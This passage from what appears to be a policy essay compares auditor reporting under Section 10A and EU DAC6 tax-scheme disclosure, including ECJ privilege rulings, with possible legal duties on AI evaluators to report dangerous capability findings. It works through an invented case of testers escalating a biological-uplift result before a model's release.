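That is about four a year for the whole American stock market. By comparison, the SEC told GAO that it had handled roughly 600 enforcement cases in its last fiscal year, about 23% of which (around 138) involved accounting or auditing. The difference is striking, even though many of those cases would not have required a Section 10A report, for instance because the auditor never noticed the problem or the company fixed it.

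The accounting profession explained this by saying that managers and boards usually act once an auditor raises an illegal act with them, which makes the later steps unnecessary. If so, the low number of reports is a sign of success. But the number would also be low if auditors avoided reaching the conclusions that trigger a report. The second step requires three separate judgments, and an auditor who doubts any one of them can stop there.

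The enforcement record offers limited evidence that auditors stayed silent. In its first review, GAO said the SEC had identified seven further cases in which an auditor or company might have had to report. Four showed no apparent illegal act, and the other three were under active investigation. Even if all three were real failures, they would be a third of the nine reports due, though this share counts only the cases the SEC noticed. By May 2003, the SEC had also brought seven actions against auditors for not reporting, and five of the auditors accepted suspensions of one to ten years.

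The reports that did arrive were useful. Of the 29 companies they named, eight had faced SEC action by May 2003 and ten were still under investigation, together 62% of the total. By comparison, Jarow and colleagues found only 14% of their sample of urgent drug-trial reports informative. The two measures differ, and an investigation may end without action, but the difference suggests that escalating concerns inside the company first screens out trivial reports, at the risk of screening out serious ones too.

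These figures do not show whether companies told their auditors less after 1996, because GAO counted reports and did not study candour. A public company cannot avoid an audit, which rules out one of the three reactions critics predict, but it can still be selective about what it shows the auditor.

A company cannot replace a difficult auditor without telling the SEC. It must file a notice within four business days when it dismisses its auditor or the auditor resigns, and it must disclose any disagreements with that auditor over the past two years. GAO reports that the SEC received about 2,800 such notices in fiscal year 2002, reviewed all of them, and used them to look for missing Section 10A reports.

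### The tax adviser reports first

Tax authorities wanted to learn about aggressive tax schemes before they lost the money. In a 2015 report on mandatory disclosure, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, compared ways to assign the duty to report. A country could require both the adviser and the taxpayer to report, which gives the authority a check on each of them but costs more. It could instead put the duty mainly on the adviser, who usually understands the scheme best and may have sold it to many clients. The OECD left the choice to governments, but recommended that countries relying on the adviser shift the duty to the taxpayer if the adviser was abroad, there was no adviser, or professional secrecy stopped the adviser from reporting.

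EU directive 2018/822, known as DAC6, follows the second model. Vlasceanu (2024) explains in *Legal Professional Privilege under DAC6 in the Wake of Recent ECJ Judgements* that advisers must notify tax authorities of cross-border arrangements that have certain "hallmarks", and that the duty passes to the taxpayer if professional secrecy exempts the adviser. The adviser generally has 30 days from when the arrangement is ready to use.

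Under DAC6, an arrangement can be reportable even if it is legal and has not yet cost any government money. In this respect DAC6 is much closer than Section 10A to a duty to report capability findings. One hallmark of a reportable arrangement is a promise by the client to keep it secret from other advisers or the tax authorities, if a tax advantage is one of the arrangement's main benefits. Most AI testing contracts contain a confidentiality clause, so the presence of one would be too common to trigger a report by itself. But a clause that forbade testers to tell a government about severe risks might be worth reporting.

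The directive covers people who design or market an arrangement and those who knowingly help with it. Each must report, but an adviser is exempt if they can prove that another adviser has already filed the same information. An adviser who would have to report in several countries can file in one and give the others proof of filing.

The American nuclear regulations can excuse someone from reporting once anybody has told the regulator in writing. The DAC6 rule is better because it requires the earlier report to contain "the same information", so an adviser who knows something important that the first report left out cannot rely on that report.

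### What the Court of Justice protected

If professional secrecy prevented a lawyer from reporting a deal, the directive originally required the lawyer to warn the other advisers on it that they had to report. If there were no other advisers, the lawyer had to warn the taxpayer. eucrim's *CJEU* describes how Belgian proceedings brought this requirement before the Court of Justice.

In *Case C‑694/20* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down lawyers' duty to warn other advisers who were not their clients. Simmons & Simmons' *DAC6 and LPP* explains that the EU's charter of fundamental rights protects both the content of a legal consultation and the fact that it took place. A warning would tell the other advisers that the client had consulted the lawyer and that the lawyer thought the arrangement reportable. Those advisers might then have to name the lawyer to the tax authority.

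Interfering with that secrecy could be lawful if it were necessary to fight aggressive tax planning. The Court held that it was unnecessary, because the other advisers already had a duty to report and the lawyer could still inform the client. The EU later amended the directive so that an exempt adviser must notify only its own client, according to KPMG's *CJEU decision on the validity of DAC6* (2024).

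In 2020 several Belgian legal and tax bodies had also challenged the directive as a whole, in what became case C-623/22. The Court upheld the directive in July 2024. PwC's *Combating aggressive tax planning* reports that the judges found its terms clear enough and its intrusion into the private lives of advisers and taxpayers precisely enough defined. They also refused to extend the 2022 ruling to other professions with a duty of secrecy, because lawyers have a special role in the administration of justice. Tax advisers who are not lawyers may therefore have to send the warning, from which lawyers are exempt.

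That September, the Court ruled on lawyers again in a case from Luxembourg (C-432/23). Luxembourg's law gave almost no protection to a lawyer's tax advice when the tax office demanded documents. The Court held that this violated the client's right to consult a lawyer in private.

The judges protected clients' candour with lawyers as a matter of principle, without estimating how many clients would stop consulting lawyers who had to report. They accepted that the state could ask other advisers to report, even if this made some clients more guarded. The rulings leave open how much reporting duties reduce candour in practice, but a carefully drafted duty on AI evaluators in Europe would probably survive a similar challenge, because evaluators do not defend anyone in court.

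### What changes for AI evaluators

An evaluator's duty of secrecy comes from its contract, and a statute can override a contract, as the FRONTIER Act would for its verifiers. A developer might try to claim legal privilege for a test by having its law firm commission it. Companies already investigate security breaches in a similar way, and CrowdStrike worked for OpenAI's lawyers after the Hugging Face attack. A reporting law should specify that ordering a test through a lawyer does not make the result privileged.

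Evaluators also have far fewer clients than auditors. A large audit firm with hundreds of clients can survive losing one. If an evaluator earned equal fees from the five leading American developers, reporting on one of them could cost it a fifth of its income, and the other four might become wary. A notice like the one companies file when they change auditors would help a little and cost almost nothing. A developer that dropped an evaluator would have to tell the authority and disclose any disagreement, and the evaluator could add its own account.

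Auditors can also compare a company's conduct with the law and detailed accounting standards, whereas evaluators have no settled standard of severity. If a law copied Section 10A's second step, evaluators would have to decide whether a finding was "material" and whether the developer's response was "appropriate", and the developer could dispute both for weeks. DAC6's hallmarks are a better model because they describe features of an arrangement and don't require a judgment about whether it is bad. A comparable AI hallmark might be that novices using the model completed a listed biological task much more often than novices without it. Experts would still have to write the list and keep it current.

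The most important difference between auditors and AI evaluators is probably access. A company that refuses to show its auditor the books cannot expect a clean audit report, which investors and regulators insist on. A developer that gives an evaluator only a week of chat access to a model may get a less informative report but can still release the model. As long as developers decide how much access to give, requiring evaluators to report dangerous findings gives developers a reason to give less, and the evaluators with the deepest access have the most to lose.

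Requiring testers to escalate inside the company first may reduce this effect. A developer that knows it will have a chance to fix a problem, or explain why it is minor, has less reason to limit testers' access than one whose testers must go straight to the government. The record of Section 10A is consistent with this but cannot prove it.

### The invented case under an escalation rule

If lawmakers copied Section 10A word for word, it would not apply to the invented case, because a model's ability to help novices with a dangerous task is not an illegal act. Suppose they replaced "illegal act" with "substantial help to novices with a listed biological task" and kept the rest. For simplicity, suppose also that every day is a working day.

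The testers get their result on day 0 and the biologist's opinion on day 3. They tell the developer's safety team that day and make sure the board knows. The safety team replies that its safeguards will block most of the help, but sends no test results. On day 10 the testers judge this reply inadequate and report to the board. The developer must notify the authority by day 11 and send the testers a copy. If no copy arrives, the testers must send their own report by day 12, which leaves the authority 16 days before the release.

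That timetable depends on the testers deciding by day 10. The early steps have no fixed deadline, so if the developer kept promising its safeguard results and the testers waited until day 24, the authority might not hear until day 26. A limit of seven days between the first written warning and the report to the board would prevent this. DAC6's 30-day limit would be too long, because even counting from day 3 it would end on day 33, five days after the release.

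The developer might instead show the testers convincing evidence that the safeguards work. The escalation would then stop inside the company, and nobody would waste an official's time. But the authority would not know that the underlying model had the ability, which would matter if someone later stole the model's weights or found a way round the safeguards.

The biologist would have no duty under Section 10A, which binds the audit firm but not the specialists it consults. DAC6 would probably treat her as someone who knowingly helped, and would excuse her only if another report contained the same information. A notice from the developer calling the result minor would omit her opinion that it was serious, so she would have to file that opinion herself or get proof that the testers had reported it.

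The developer could also end the testers' contract on day 5. Section 10A sets out what an auditor must do after resigning, but doesn't cover a company dismissing the auditor before the report to the board. A duty to notify the authority of the dismissal within four business days would alert it by day 9. The testers would need the right to attach the biologist's opinion to that notice, or the authority would learn only that the contract had ended.
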